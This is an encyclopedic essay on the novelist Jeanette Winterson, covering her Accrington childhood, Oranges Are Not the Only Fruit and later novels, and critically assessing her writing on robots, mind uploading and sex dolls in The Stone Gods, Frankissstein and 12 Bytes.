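# Jeanette Winterson: from Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit to writing on AI

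## Education, books, teaching and honours

Jeanette Winterson (born 27 August 1959) is an English novelist, essayist and broadcaster. She became known at twenty-five for *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), a novel about a girl who grows up among Pentecostal Christians in Lancashire and falls in love with another girl. She has since written more than twenty books. Some of the later ones, chiefly the novel *Frankissstein* (2019) and the essay collection *12 Bytes* (2021), are about computers, robots and the future of the human body.

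Her degree is in English, and nothing in her career before these books marked her as an authority on machines. But she had a large readership and an early start, since both books came out before ChatGPT made artificial intelligence (AI) a subject of everyday talk. The Booker Prize judges longlisted *Frankissstein* in 2019, according to The Booker Prizes' *Jeanette Winterson* page, and the University of Oxford made her its Visiting Professor of Creative Media. Her first lecture there was on language in the time of tabloids, TikTok, conspiracy cults, Brexit and AI, according to the university's notice *Recording of Jeanette Winterson's Visiting Professor of Creative Media talk now available*.

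Readers need four terms to follow Winterson's writing on AI. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present physical and mental limits. Posthuman describes a being, or a future, that is no longer human in the biological sense. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text; ChatGPT runs on one.

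### Accrington, Oxford and Pandora Press

Winterson's birth mother was a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old machinist in a Manchester clothing factory. In January 1960 John and Constance Winterson adopted the baby and took her home to Accrington, a Lancashire mill town. The couple belonged to the Elim Pentecostal Church, an evangelical denomination, and intended her to be a missionary. On her website, Winterson describes a terraced house with an outside toilet and no books except the Bible and some commentaries on it. Constance read the Bible aloud every day, from Genesis to Revelation. Winterson is grateful for this, because the King James translation uses the English of Shakespeare and she thinks hearing it daily gave her a command of language that she might otherwise have lacked because of her class and schooling.

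The shelves were bare for religious reasons, not because of poverty. Winterson said in an interview with High Profiles that Constance believed anything secular would do enormous damage to the spiritual. Winterson read novels in secret until Constance found the books and burned them. *Why be happy when you could be normal? by Jeanette Winterson* (Akbar, 2011) recounts that when Winterson was sixteen, Constance discovered she was involved with a girl and arranged an exorcism. Winterson left home that year. She slept in a tent, on friends' floors and in a Mini while she studied for her A levels, and supported herself by selling ice cream, working on the market and helping at a funeral parlour. She then worked in a mental hospital for a year, and later used most of these experiences in *Oranges*.

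Winterson read English at St Catherine's College, Oxford, from 1978 to 1981, and by her own account was out of place and out of her depth there. Virginia Woolf became one of her models, though Winterson recalls in *An Anniversary That Bears Fruit* (2025) that the course left Woolf out and that the men in charge considered her a minor writer.

After Oxford she worked at the Roundhouse, a London theatre, where she swept floors, sold programmes and drove its director, Thelma Holt, around town. Her website next describes her applying to be the publicist at Pandora Press, a new feminist publisher. She did not get the job, but the stories she told at the interview interested the woman in charge, Philippa Brewster, who said, "If you can write it the way you tell it, I'll buy it."

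The London Review of Books' review of Winterson's memoir, *Why Be Happy When You Could Be Normal?*, is by a former friend who met her when she was women's editor at Brilliance Books, a small gay publishing house in Clerkenwell. Winterson showed the friend a few handwritten pages of something like prose poetry, including a line about a mother who felt she owned her daughter. When the friend asked what the line meant, Winterson told her the whole history, including the church, the girl and the three-day exorcism. The friend advised her, much as Brewster did, that the more plainly she wrote it, the better it would be. Pandora also published a more practical book by Winterson, a guide to fitness for the modern woman, which Devers mentions in a profile for *Prospect* magazine.

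### Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit

Pandora published Winterson's *Oranges Are Not The Only Fruit* in March 1985. Its heroine, also called Jeanette, is an adopted only child whose mother is training her to be a missionary. The novel is comic from the first page, where the narrator says of her parents, "My father liked to watch the wrestling, my mother liked to wrestle". When Jeanette goes deaf, the congregation mistakes her silence for religious rapture until one church member notices that she is ill. At school, her embroidery about damnation alarms the teachers.

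Jeanette then meets Melanie, who works on a fish stall, and brings her to church, where Melanie converts. They become lovers. The pastor denounces them in front of the congregation, and Melanie repents at once. Jeanette does not, so the elders try to drive out her demons and her mother locks her in the parlour for thirty-six hours without food. There she has a vision of an orange demon and decides to keep it. She pretends to repent, rises in the church as a preacher and Sunday-school teacher, and begins an affair with another convert, Katy. This time the elders conclude that they have given a woman too much authority, and order her to stop preaching. She leaves the church, and her mother makes her leave home. At the end she visits her mother, who has softened a little and still listens to the missionary reports on the radio.

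Winterson named the eight chapters of *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* after the first eight books of the Bible, Genesis to Ruth, and interspersed the realistic story with fairy tales and Arthurian episodes. The longest of these follows Winnet Stonejar, a girl whom a sorcerer adopts and then banishes for falling in love, which retells the expulsion in the Lancashire family row as a legend. At a talk in Shanghai in August 2026, reported by Zhu (2026) in *珍妮特·温特森*, Winterson said she chose the chapter titles because she had realised that she could rewrite the story, not because she meant to set herself up as God or any kind of authority.

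The book won the Whitbread Prize for a First Novel. Winterson then scripted it as a three-part serial, which Beeban Kidron directed and the BBC broadcast in January 1990. The serial won the BAFTA, the main British television award, for best drama, and Geraldine McEwan won best actress for playing the mother. Winterson renamed the heroine Jess for the screen because she did not want viewers to take the serial for a factual record of her life.

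English exam boards have since set the novel for GCSE and A level. Winterson has never liked the label "lesbian novel"; she objects that straight fiction is supposed to be for everyone while a book with a gay character is supposed to be only for gay readers. The novel still mattered a great deal to gay readers. The American novelist Garth Greenwell, who grew up gay in the South before the internet, told Devers that finding Winterson's work was "mind-blowing".

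A reviewer in the London Review of Books dissents, calling *Oranges* very good of its kind but erratic, with lumpy fables and stretches of sermon. The review quotes a passage from the "Deuteronomy" chapter in which the narrator lectures the reader on history and Pol Pot. The reviewer argues that this hectoring voice was already present in the first book, before Winterson was famous, and has sometimes looked like the manner Winterson prefers. The reviewer also rejects Winterson's claim, in a 1991 introduction, that *Oranges* was unlike any other novel, calling it a Bildungsroman, a novel of growing up, and no worse for being one.

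### Shifting time, unfixed gender, old stories

Her second novel, *Boating for Beginners*, also came out in 1985. It is a comic version of Noah's flood in which Noah, who owns a pleasure boat, manufactures God. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Winterson, Jeanette*, Winterson based the passages in which Noah makes God on the making of the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. So she was already reworking Shelley's story of an artificial creature thirty-four years before *Frankissstein*.

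*The Passion* (1987) is set during the Napoleonic Wars. Its two narrators are Henri, a French soldier who works in Napoleon's kitchens, and Villanelle, a Venetian boatman's daughter with webbed feet. Villanelle dresses as a boy to work in a casino and literally loses her heart to a woman, so it has to be stolen back. The book won the John Llewellyn Rhys Prize.

In *Sexing the Cherry* (1989), a giantess called the Dog Woman rescues an orphan, Jordan, from the Thames around the time of the English Civil War. The pair have counterparts in modern London, and the twelve dancing princesses of the fairy tale describe how their marriages turned out. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the pattern of characters who persist through changes of period and sex to Woolf's *Orlando* (1928), and finds it more fully developed here than in *The Passion*.

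*Written on the Body* (1992) has a contemporary setting and much less magic. Its unnamed narrator, whose sex Winterson never discloses, remembers a love affair with Louise, a married woman with leukaemia. In the middle of the book, the narrator goes through Louise's body part by part, turning the language of an anatomy textbook into a love poem. It is one of the few Winterson novels without an audiobook, perhaps because a reader's voice would tend to suggest the narrator's sex.

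She continued to retell old stories, with Atlas and Heracles in *Weight* (2005), the Pendle witch trials of 1612 in *The Daylight Gate* (2012) and Shakespeare's *The Winter's Tale* in *The Gap of Time* (2015). In *The Stone Gods* (2007) and *Frankissstein*, she uses the same devices to write about robots and AI.

Winterson described the criticism she received in the 1990s and 2000s as terrible and constant, according to a writer in the New Statesman (2023). The writer cites James Wood, who began a 1994 review with the common opinion that each new Winterson book was poorer than the last. Winterson remembers journalists mocking her private life as well as her work. In 2025 she wrote that the same media now call her a National Treasure.

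### What the memoir adds, and what neither book can prove

Winterson wrote about Accrington again in *Why Be Happy When You Could Be Normal?* (2011). The title is something Constance said to her as she was leaving home. Much of the first half covers the same events as *Oranges*, this time as fact, and the second half describes a breakdown and the search for her birth mother, Ann.

The biggest change from *Oranges* to the memoir *Why Be Happy When You Could Be Normal?* is the mother. The memoir starts with Constance's explanation for a disappointing child, "The Devil led us to the wrong crib", then mentions the revolver she kept in the duster drawer. It is still funny, but this woman is a depressive who stays up all night baking to avoid sharing a bed with her husband. The London Review of Books finds her darker than the mother in the novel, who was at least a life-force. The preaching, which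 the girl in *Oranges* enjoyed and was good at, has almost disappeared.

Winterson calls *Oranges* a "cover version", a story she could live with when the real one was too painful. In *A mother's cruelty drove her to write*, Farrell (2012) says that the fictional parts of the novel are the characters who help Jeanette, and that Winterson had no such allies in life. Elsie, the old woman who reads poetry to the child in hospital, did not exist, and Winterson says in the memoir that she invented her because she wished it had been that way. The novel is therefore not evidence that any adult in the congregation took the girl's side. Winterson has been consistent about this. In the 2025 essay, she says the book was fiction from the start and calls its narrator an avatar of herself. She adds that in 1985 people assumed women wrote confession and left experiment to men.

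The London Review of Books gives good reasons not to treat the memoir as the corrected version of the novel. It examines a scene in which Winterson and Constance, each in a phone box, argue about the newly published novel. Constance complains that the book has won a prize, but if the call came soon after publication, the Whitbread was still months away. Winterson says she brought up Henry James's sneer about Jane Austen working on four inches of ivory, but the phrase is Austen's own, from a letter of 1816, and the ivory was two inches wide. The call may still have happened, but these details show that the dialogue is a reconstruction, made a quarter of a century later by someone with a point to make. Other conversations in the memoir may well be the same.

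The part about Ann is more reliable than the childhood chapters, which rely on memory, because it draws on something close to notes made at the time. Winterson told Kirkus Reviews that she began writing during the search, for herself, because she kept blanking out and forgetting what had happened.

The account of Winterson's childhood rests largely on her own word. The former friend heard about the deafness and the exorcism from her before *Oranges* existed, which at least rules out the idea that she worked them up afterwards to match a successful novel. We also know from Winterson that Constance sent a furious note when the book appeared. The broad outline is probably sound, as she has told it in much the same way for forty years. But she is effectively the only witness to particular scenes, and she has said openly that she reads herself "as a fiction as well as a fact".

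Winterson also skips roughly a quarter of a century in the memoir, from her first year at Oxford to 2007. In those years she published all the novels from *Oranges* to *The Powerbook* (2000), which is set partly in cyberspace, so the memoir is little help in understanding how she became interested in computers.

### Manchester and the public honours

In 2012 Winterson became professor of creative writing at the University of Manchester. She succeeded the Irish novelist Colm Tóibín, who had held the post for a year after Martin Amis's four years. The university's announcement, *Winterson becomes Manchester Professor*, describes a two-year appointment from October, in which she would teach a workshop and a seminar for master's students, lecture to undergraduates and hold four public events a year with literary guests. Winterson's website gives 2013 as the starting date, but the announcement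 is more reliable because it dates from the time of the appointment.

The Centre for New Writing made Winterson's two-year appointment permanent in 2017, its tenth-anniversary year, according to the University of Manchester's *Kamila Shamsie among award-winning authors joining Centre for New Writing*. Her teaching load seems to have shrunk at some point, since she now describes it as two days a week for twelve weeks a year, on the master's course only. She still holds the chair under a slightly different title, Professor of New Writing, which appeared on the University of Manchester's *Jeanette Winterson* staff page in June 2026 and on Penguin's *Jeanette Winterson* page in September.

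Winterson became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the 2006 New Year Honours and a Commander (CBE), the rank above, in the 2018 Birthday Honours, both times for services to literature. The Royal Society of Literature elected her a fellow in 2016. In 2018 she also gave the Richard Dimbleby Lecture, which the BBC televises, on the centenary of the first votes for women in British parliamentary elections. She published the text as *Courage Calls to Courage Everywhere*. On her website she says that she has accepted only two honorary degrees, from Manchester and Oxford. Her Manchester staff page lists a third, from Catalonia, which may be more recent.

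Yu Shi's Chinese translation of *Oranges*, first published in 2010, has sold more than a million copies, according to China Daily's *Literary icon launches the Chinese edition of her latest work* (2026). Winterson made her third book tour of China in August 2026 to launch *Love*, a selection from her earlier books, and people queued for hours to hear her in Shanghai.

*The Times* reported in June 2025 that the Royal Shakespeare Company was developing a musical of *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit*, directed by Josie Rourke and with songs by Lucy Spraggan. Winterson is adapting the novel herself and was still working on it a year later, according to the Manchester staff page.

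## Computers, robots and AI in the fiction

Winterson wrote about science in her novels long before she wrote about robots. *Sexing the Cherry* (1989) opens with an epigraph about solid matter being mostly empty space, and *Gut Symmetries* (1997) has physicists as leading characters. Alice, an English theoretical physicist, begins an affair with Jove, an American physicist, on a boat in the mid-Atlantic. She then confronts his wife, Stella, and falls in love with her too. The "Gut" of the title refers to a Grand Unified Theory, a single theory that would cover several of the basic forces of nature. Penguin Random House, the book's American publisher, advertises it with the idea that any accurate theory of this kind must include desire.

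Jenny Turner, writing in the London Review of Books in 2000, thought little of the physics in *Gut Symmetries*. The lovers cross the ocean by boat instead of flying, and write letters instead of telephoning. They never go near a laboratory or a particle accelerator, and the hero likes superstrings, the tiny vibrating threads that some physicists think matter consists of, because they remind him of his mother's spaghetti. She argued that Winterson was too attracted to science to leave it to writers who understood it, and too repelled by it to think its images through. If so, the novel is good evidence that physics interested Winterson in 1997, but not that she understood it.

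Winterson turned to computers in *The PowerBook* (2000). Ali, or Alix, writes stories to order by email, and customers can be the hero of their own lives for a night. They risk leaving the story as somebody else, according to Penguin's *The Powerbook* page. One commission turns into a love affair with a married customer that moves between Paris, Capri, London and cyberspace.

*Jeanette Winterson's vision of the future of AI is messianic* (Thomas-Corr, 2021) dates Winterson's fascination with both the internet and machine intelligence to *The PowerBook*. This is right about the internet but a little early for machine intelligence, since a thinking machine did not appear in her fiction until seven years later. The computer in *The PowerBook* carries messages and lets people pretend to be someone else, as Villanelle had done in *The Passion* by changing her clothes.

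### Spike and Billie Crusoe

Winterson's *The Stone Gods* (2007) begins on Orbus, a planet much like Earth that its inhabitants have nearly used up. The narrator, Billie Crusoe, works for a government called the Central Power, making its policies sound appealing. Robots issue parking fines, clean floors and apologise on the telephone. The Robo sapiens, which is far more capable, is the first artificial creature that looks and acts human and can evolve, within limits, as humans do.

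In *The Stone Gods*, a robot named Spike has just returned from exploring Planet Blue, which people might colonise. The Central Power intends to drain her data and dismantle her to keep her knowledge from enemies. Billie tells herself that robots are only machines, so nobody feels sorry for them. But Billie has already blushed at a look from Spike, and sex between species is punishable by death on their planet.

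Billie's boss forces her to join the next mission to Planet Blue, and Spike travels with her. On the way they argue about what a person is. Spike asks whether Billie would still be Billie without her arms, legs, ears, nose, eyes and tongue. Billie would, so she must be something other than her body. "You locate yourself in consciousness," Spike tells her, "and I, too, am a conscious being." The argument that Billie is not her body is stronger than the claim that Spike is conscious. Winterson never gives Billie more evidence for that claim than Spike's word and behaviour, and Billie is won over by falling in love.

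She answers the question differently, reflecting that a robot is a moving lump of metal and a human is a moving lump of flesh, usually a less sensitive one. Gibson (2016), in *From Master(y) Narratives to Matter Narratives*, uses this comparison to argue that Winterson is mocking the transhumanist wish to engineer the body to perfection, since the people of Orbus have stopped themselves ageing and are bored with sex. On his account, Spike is important because she shows that even metal can be alive, which is nearly the opposite of her own claim that the body does not matter. The novel supports both views. Lying next to Spike at night, Billie notices that she does not breathe and still calls her a living thing. But in the last part of the novel, on an Earth recovering from nuclear war, Winterson carries out the amputation that the first Spike only imagined, and a new Spike is just a head.

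The pair recur throughout the book. Planet Blue turns out to be Earth in the age of the dinosaurs, and the colonists wreck its climate with an asteroid. In the next part, Billy is a sailor stranded on Easter Island, where the islanders have felled their trees to put up statues, and his lover is a man named Spikker. Later Billie finds the manuscript of *The Stone Gods* on the London Underground. This is metafiction, fiction that draws attention to its own making. According to Gibson, it is based on a real incident in which one of Winterson's editors left an unfinished copy on the Tube.

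In the Los Angeles Times review *A sci-fi tale of love and survival*, Kai Maristed admired the urgency of *The Stone Gods* but thought Pink, a silly minor character, was livelier than Billie and Spike, who make too many pronouncements. Critics later said much the same about *Frankissstein*.

### Frankissstein: two Shelleys

Winterson first read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* at twenty, alone in a hut by the sea. She told Devers (2019), in *Weird science*, that its bleak view of human ingenuity frightened her, and that it gave her courage because a young woman had written it. Winterson's *Frankissstein* combines the story of how Shelley wrote the novel with a modern version of its plot.

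The older timeline of *Frankissstein* starts at Lake Geneva in 1816, where Mary and Percy Shelley, Lord Byron, his doctor Polidori and Mary's stepsister Claire Clairmont spend a wet summer competing to write ghost stories. Winterson then follows Mary through the deaths of three of her children and her husband to a late meeting with Byron's daughter, the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The other timeline is set in Britain and the United States around 2018, with technology a little ahead of what existed. Its narrator is Ry Shelley, a transgender doctor. Byron's counterpart is Ron Lord, who makes sex robots. Polidori's is Polly D, a *Vanity Fair* journalist, and Claire Clairmont's is Claire, an evangelical Christian.

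Victor Stein is a professor of AI and Ry's lover. Julie Carlson points out in The Georgia Review's *on Frankissstein* that he is the only main modern character whose counterpart is a fictional person, Victor Frankenstein, rather than one of the party at the lake.

The two stories have names in common, and Sheppard (2019), in *Reanimating "Frankenstein"*, notes that Ry and Mary also make the same remark about the human heart, "Any butcher will sell you one", a few pages apart. Both stories are about the wish to undo death, but Frankenstein wanted to put life back into a dead body, while Stein wants to recover a mind and house it somewhere else.

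Stein pursues this in tunnels under Manchester, where Ry brings him body parts from the hospital. He also has his mentor's head, which was preserved by cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology will revive them. He plans to scan the brain, but the procedure goes wrong. Ry, Lord, Claire and Polly D get out of the tunnels, and Stein disappears.

The four episodes that break the pattern are set in 1818 in Bedlam, the London asylum, where Mary Shelley visits an inmate who says he is Victor Frankenstein. He begs her to unmake him, but she cannot, because he has never lived. Carlson observes that this Frankenstein accepts responsibility for the harm he has done, which Shelley's never does. Stein also accepts no responsibility before he leaves.

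Carlson says Winterson's riskiest choice was to leave out the creature's own story, the part of *Frankenstein* in which he teaches himself from books and asks his maker for a companion. She suggests that Winterson had already told that story as her own, in her memoir about an unwanted child who read in secret. This is a guess, though it fits. The omission also means that, in a novel about AI, readers hear a great deal from the people who want to make new minds but nothing from a mind that one of them has made. Spike had provided that perspective in *The Stone Gods*.

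### Stein's promise and Lord's factory

Stein's case for a future without bodies starts from the idea that a person is information. To explain brain upload, the transfer of a mind from brain to computer, he tells Lord that once Lord's body wears out, he could be a file with his name on it and then download himself into any form he liked. If people can choose their bodies, or do without them, divisions that depend on the body matter less. When a woman in one of his audiences asks whether women will be the first to become obsolete, Stein replies that AI "need not replicate outmoded gender prejudices". He looks forward to a world without labels, "and that includes binaries like male and female, black and white, rich and poor".

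Stein's argument has two weak points. He treats "need not", which describes a possibility, as a forecast. And getting rid of bodies would not by itself get rid of the rich, because wealth is not a property of bodies and the rich would presumably own the computers.

Stein sees Ry as living proof that the body is optional. "You chose to intervene in your own evolution," he tells them, and he calls them a harbinger of the future. Ry is less sure, and worries that Stein values them for being a hybrid and for the deliveries from the hospital. Ry describes themselves more modestly, saying, "I live with doubleness." They went to the trouble of changing their body in order to live in it, which suggests that the body matters a good deal. Stein also still relies on labels himself, and during sex with Ry he keeps insisting that he is not gay.

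Lord does more to undermine his argument. He is a divorced Welshman who has moved back in with his mother and sells what he calls XX-BOTS. He proudly describes his factory, where the torsos come through on overhead wires, followed by the arms and then the legs. The legs are a little longer than a human woman's because, he says, "This is fantasy, not nature". He offers trade-ins and upgrades. The Canberra Times singles out a 1970s feminist model called Germaine, which only masochists and a few university professors rent. Claire condemns the business at first but becomes a partner in it after seeing a religious use for the robots.

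Lord also pays for Stein's research (Mond, 2019, *Ian Mond Reviews Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson*). Stein promises an end to male and female, yet he depends on the profits Lord makes from manufacturing an exaggerated version of the female. Winterson can counter Stein by showing who funds him and what the customers are buying, so she does not need anyone to refute him in debate.

### Devanny's reading

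In *Radical and Regressive*, Devanny (2026) treats this contrast as central to Winterson's writing on AI. She reads *The Stone Gods* and *Frankissstein* together with *12 Bytes*, in which Winterson criticises sex robots in her own name. Devanny argues that Winterson sees AI as able to free people from the limits of the body, including gender, yet imagines it as the "inevitable perpetuation of female subjugation".

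Devanny's best evidence is Spike. Spike calls gender "a human concept", which implies that a robot could do without it. But her makers gave her the looks of a film star, and the men on her first mission used her for sex. When Billie objects that Spike was also the most advanced member of the crew, Spike answers, "I'm still a woman." The scene supports Devanny's reading, because the most sophisticated machine ever built has a job that men thought up for her, and her intelligence does not protect her.

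AI is less clearly the cause. On Orbus, genetic engineering has done the same to human women. No woman stops her ageing later than thirty, while men can stop in their late forties and look distinguished. One wife wants doctors to make her twelve again because her husband chases schoolgirls. The demand comes before either technology, as Devanny partly concedes when she blames the limits of technology, or at least the people who control it.

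"Inevitable" is also too strong for *The Stone Gods*. Spike departs from what her makers intended. She asks for Billie as her interviewer, stays behind with her on Planet Blue when the crew leaves, and two parts later she and another Billie are hiding from the corporation that now governs. History repeats itself in the novel as one world after another is ruined, but Spike tells Billie that the universe is "neither random nor determined" and that people can intervene. Devanny ends by calling the two novels cautionary tales with "potentially regressive" consequences, and a warning only makes sense if the outcome can be avoided.

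*Frankissstein* supports her view better. Lord's robots work, sell and come in a range of models, while Stein's attempt at uploading never gets beyond a lecture and a failed experiment. Ry is the only character whom technology has helped out of the old categories, and that technology was medical rather than AI.

### Too much research?

*Frankissstein* was one of the thirteen books on the 2019 Booker Prize longlist but did not reach the shortlist of six. The judges called it "a joyful comedy", according to The Irish Times' *Kevin Barry longlisted for 2019 Booker Prize* (2019).

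Reviewers liked the boldness of *Frankissstein*. Sam Byers of *The Guardian*, in an extract on the review aggregator Book Marks, found it inventive and skilfully built. The most common complaint was that Winterson showed off her research. Williams (2019), in *Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson review*, enjoyed the book but called it overstuffed, with "the research bursting its stitches" and characters who too often became mouthpieces for theories. Thomas-Corr also enjoyed it, but felt at times that Winterson had tried to turn three years of articles from *The Atlantic*, *New Scientist* and *Wired* into a novel. Sheppard, another admirer, sometimes found it stifling.

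The novelist Benjamin Myers wrote the harshest review, *Jeanette Winterson's Frankenstein update suffers from an identity crisis* (2019). He found the conversations between Ry and Stein didactic and wholly implausible, and noted that Ry, supposedly a practising doctor, asks what the limbs are for only after delivering them. He thought the main question of what happens to humans once something more advanced supersedes them got lost among scenes that belonged in a *Carry On* film.

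Carlson defends the lectures by arguing that Winterson meant to unsettle the usual split between ideas and feeling. Perhaps she did, but the lectures are still long. The complaint about them is probably fair, since people who loved the book report the same thing as people who disliked it. Research on AI cannot be the whole cause, though, because reviewers had found the same sermonising in *The Stone Gods* and even in *Oranges*.

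Reviewers have linked Winterson's views to different characters. Devers likens her optimism to Stein's, while the Canberra reviewer hears her comments on society in the voice of Lord. Stein and Lord are unlikely both to speak for her on the future of women. Stein is eloquent, and some of what he says resembles what Winterson has since said herself. But Ry, who loves him, also considers him an egomaniac, his experiment fails, and Winterson does not give him the last word. The novel is evidence that by 2019 she was thinking hard about mind uploading and gender, but readers need her nonfiction to know what she believed about them.

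### The widow and the avatar

Winterson returned to the subject in *Night Side of the River* (2023), a collection of ghost stories, some traditional and some about apps and virtual worlds. In one, a widow keeps an avatar of her dead husband in the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting. She adjusts him into the husband she would have liked. "He was lousy in life," Winterson says in Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, and he is no better as an avatar. He runs off with another avatar, who wants to build a golf course. The widow decides she would rather love a different character, a charming Cuban who was only ever a program but seems to care about her.

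The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is unenthusiastic about the collection, and finds that Winterson draws lessons from material that other writers would trust to be interesting in itself. The lesson here is at least new for Winterson. Stein hoped to save the actual mind of a dead man. The widow has only a likeness, which she can edit, and it still disappoints her. She doesn't have the kind of argument with the Cuban that Billie and Spike had in 2007 about who is conscious, and settles for being treated better than her husband treated her.

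## The case made in 12 Bytes

Winterson set out her own views on AI in *12 Bytes*, a book of twelve essays that Jonathan Cape published in July 2021. The book grew out of her private reading. In 2009 she read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence and that people will merge with them. In the introduction, which appears on Penguin's *12 Bytes* (2023) page, she says she had to read Kurzweil twice, once for the sense and once for the detail.

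After that she read *New Scientist* and *Wired* every week, along with the technology pieces in *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic*, and used *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* to track where the money was going. Thomas-Corr was therefore about right to suspect that *Frankissstein* came out of a pile of magazines. But Winterson came to Kurzweil two years after publishing *The Stone Gods*, so he had no influence on Spike. Stubbings writes in *The internet of things* that Kurzweil persuaded her that progress towards merging people with AI was already irreversible.

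Winterson arranged the essays in four "zones": "The Past", "What's Your Superpower", "Sex and Other Stories" and "The Future". Each essay is about 5,000 words long and can be read alone, and she admits to some repetition. She wrote for people who imagine they are not much interested in AI. The first subtitle was *How We Got Here; Where We Might Go Next*, and Thomas-Corr was relieved to find at least a "might" in it. The Australian edition that Stubbings reviewed already had a new subtitle without the "might", *How artificial intelligence will change the way we live and love*. The Vintage paperback of October 2022 has the new subtitle too, and Winterson added a chapter for that edition.

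### Alternative intelligence

Winterson ends the introduction by proposing to call AI "alternative" rather than "artificial" intelligence, because "artificial" makes the machine sound like an imitation of the real thing and "we need alternatives". She argues that people like to separate themselves from one another, usually in hierarchies, and from the rest of nature by believing they are superior to it. In her view, this habit has put the planet in danger, and people will end up fighting over whatever is left. She thinks computing might help to break the habit because it connects things, and that people need all the intelligence they can get, human or machine.

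The weak step in the argument is the move from AI being different from us to AI being helpful. A mind could be quite unlike ours and still have nothing useful to suggest about war or the climate. It could also pick up our habits from its training data, as Winterson argues elsewhere in the book.

Winterson (2022) uses "alternative intelligence" differently in *Is humanity smart enough to survive itself?*, a TED talk released as a podcast in August 2022. There, it means what human and machine intelligence form when they meld. She explains why she wants this by asking whether people are smart enough to survive how smart they are.

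In *A Dozen More Bytes*, a lecture he gave in Spain, the political theorist John Keane (2025) finds the new name unconvincing because Winterson never defines intelligence. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several intelligences, for words, numbers, music, movement and so on. Keane adds the intelligence of emotions. When women talk through their anger at how men treat them at work, he says, the anger is part of the reasoning. If many kinds of intelligence already exist, it is hard to know what the machine is an alternative to.

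Winterson looks forward to "intelligence without a specific or permanent form", a phrase Allington quotes from the book in *Freewheeling Futures*. This is her best answer, and it leaves room for Gardner's variety, but it isn't a definition. Thomas-Corr complains that Winterson blurs the AI of 2021, which targeted advertisements and recognised faces, with an AGI that nobody had built. Without a definition, readers can't easily tell which one she means in a given sentence.

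### More life

Winterson thinks AI will change people's relation to time more than their relation to space. She takes the idea from the critic Harold Bloom, who in *The Book of J* (1990) translated God's blessing to Israel as "More Life into a Time Without Boundaries". She says most people want space without boundaries instead, and gives land-grabs and the rockets of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as examples. A neuron fires about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles in that time, and computers have no fixed lifespan. AI may help people slow ageing, and she mentions Aubrey de Grey, who thinks lives of 1,000 years are possible. If that fails, she sees brain upload as another option, which might make dying a choice.

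*12 Bytes* confuses processing speed with lifespan here. A faster processor gets more done in an hour, but it doesn't make anyone live longer. Medicine or uploading would have to do that, and thousand-year lives and uploaded minds are as hypothetical in 2026 as they were when Winterson wrote the book.

Winterson was keen on mind uploading. In an interview from the summer the book was published, she said she would love to leave her body behind and download herself into other forms (Cripps, 2022, *The biggest threat to us all isn't Brexit or Covid*). In the book she promises that "Nothing need be lost in a reality that is not biological". She has since given up part of this view. At the Sydney Writers' Festival in May 2025, she told the AI researcher Toby Walsh that an uploaded mind would not be a replica, but "very partial because of all our embodied understanding" (transcript in UNSW Sydney,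 *The Art & Science of AI*).

Several critics see the influence of Winterson's chapel upbringing in these ideas. Keane calls her post-human future a worldly version of the Rapture, the moment when Jesus returns and takes up the saved. Thomas-Corr says the book turns into a sermon on surrender to a higher power whenever Winterson's scepticism fades. Much in the book supports these readings. Winterson expects AGI to resemble Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that distrusted the body, and also Buddhism, since it would care about connections rather than things. Allington follows the comparison but doubts that Buddhist enlightenment has much to do with a machine that makes its own decisions.

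Winterson anticipated this criticism. She writes that people from religious homes are "fascinated and horrified in equal measure" by how much AI enthusiasm resembles old-time religion. In Sydney she went further and wondered whether her upbringing had hardwired the idea into her and she had imposed it on the present. Her answer is disarming, but it also gives readers another reason to attribute the forecast to her temperament.

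### Teddy bears and sex dolls

Her argument about attachment doesn't depend on believing in uploading. On the Penguin podcast, she says that people start to form a relationship with anything they can talk to. Children do this with teddy bears, which aren't alive. People will become more attached to a machine that talks back, so scientists' warnings that a chatbot is not a friend will make little difference. In *12 Bytes* she calls robots "transitional objects", the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's term for the bear or blanket that helps a small child to manage without its mother. She made the argument more briefly at a talk reported in the New Statesman, asking what Christians who are still worried about boys kissing boys will do "when you fall in love with your operating system".

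On the podcast she then makes the more doubtful argument that it may not matter whether the machine cares, because people are so often wrong about whether another person loves them. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls such love a delusion. But the machine, unlike a human partner, usually belongs to a company that keeps a record of the conversations. Winterson writes in *12 Bytes* that people have accepted "levels of surveillance dictators could only dream about", and she told Cripps that in a fully smart house everything a person does will be known. She doesn't quite connect this to her argument about love, though a machine that someone loved would be an extremely effective listening device. By 2025 she was more careful, and told Walsh that an AI friend was all right if it worked for someone but was no substitute for people.

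Winterson is much less forgiving about sex robots. Allington notes that she welcomes helper bots and pet bots and says a close relationship with an AI doll "is not odd", yet dismisses sex dolls as "comic-book femalettes". Stubbings repeats her evidence that buyers of a doll called Harmony can choose among 42 nipple colours and 14 styles of labia, and that manufacturers program other dolls to resist so that the owner "can simulate rape". According to Keane, Winterson says 95 per cent of the industry caters to men.

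The two attitudes are compatible because Winterson objects to the kind of woman the dolls are made to imitate, not to loving a machine. This woman is always willing, or unwilling on request. The idea of her is much older than the dolls, so Winterson calls them a new way of spreading an old disease, misogyny. She had already made the same argument through comedy in *Frankissstein*, with Ron Lord's factory, and Devanny relies on this part of the essays. Winterson does allow that the dolls might loosen conventional ideas about monogamy.

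### Lovelace and the geek gene

Winterson wanted to know why so few women went into computing, and whether that had always been true. She starts with Ada Lovelace, who worked with Charles Babbage on his Analytical Engine, the first recorded design for a computer. Lovelace said it would weave algebraic patterns as the Jacquard loom, which ran on punched cards, wove flowers and leaves. This is a good place for a writer from a cotton town to begin, since the machines that filled the Lancashire mills led to the computer. Winterson later turns to women such as Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at NASA.

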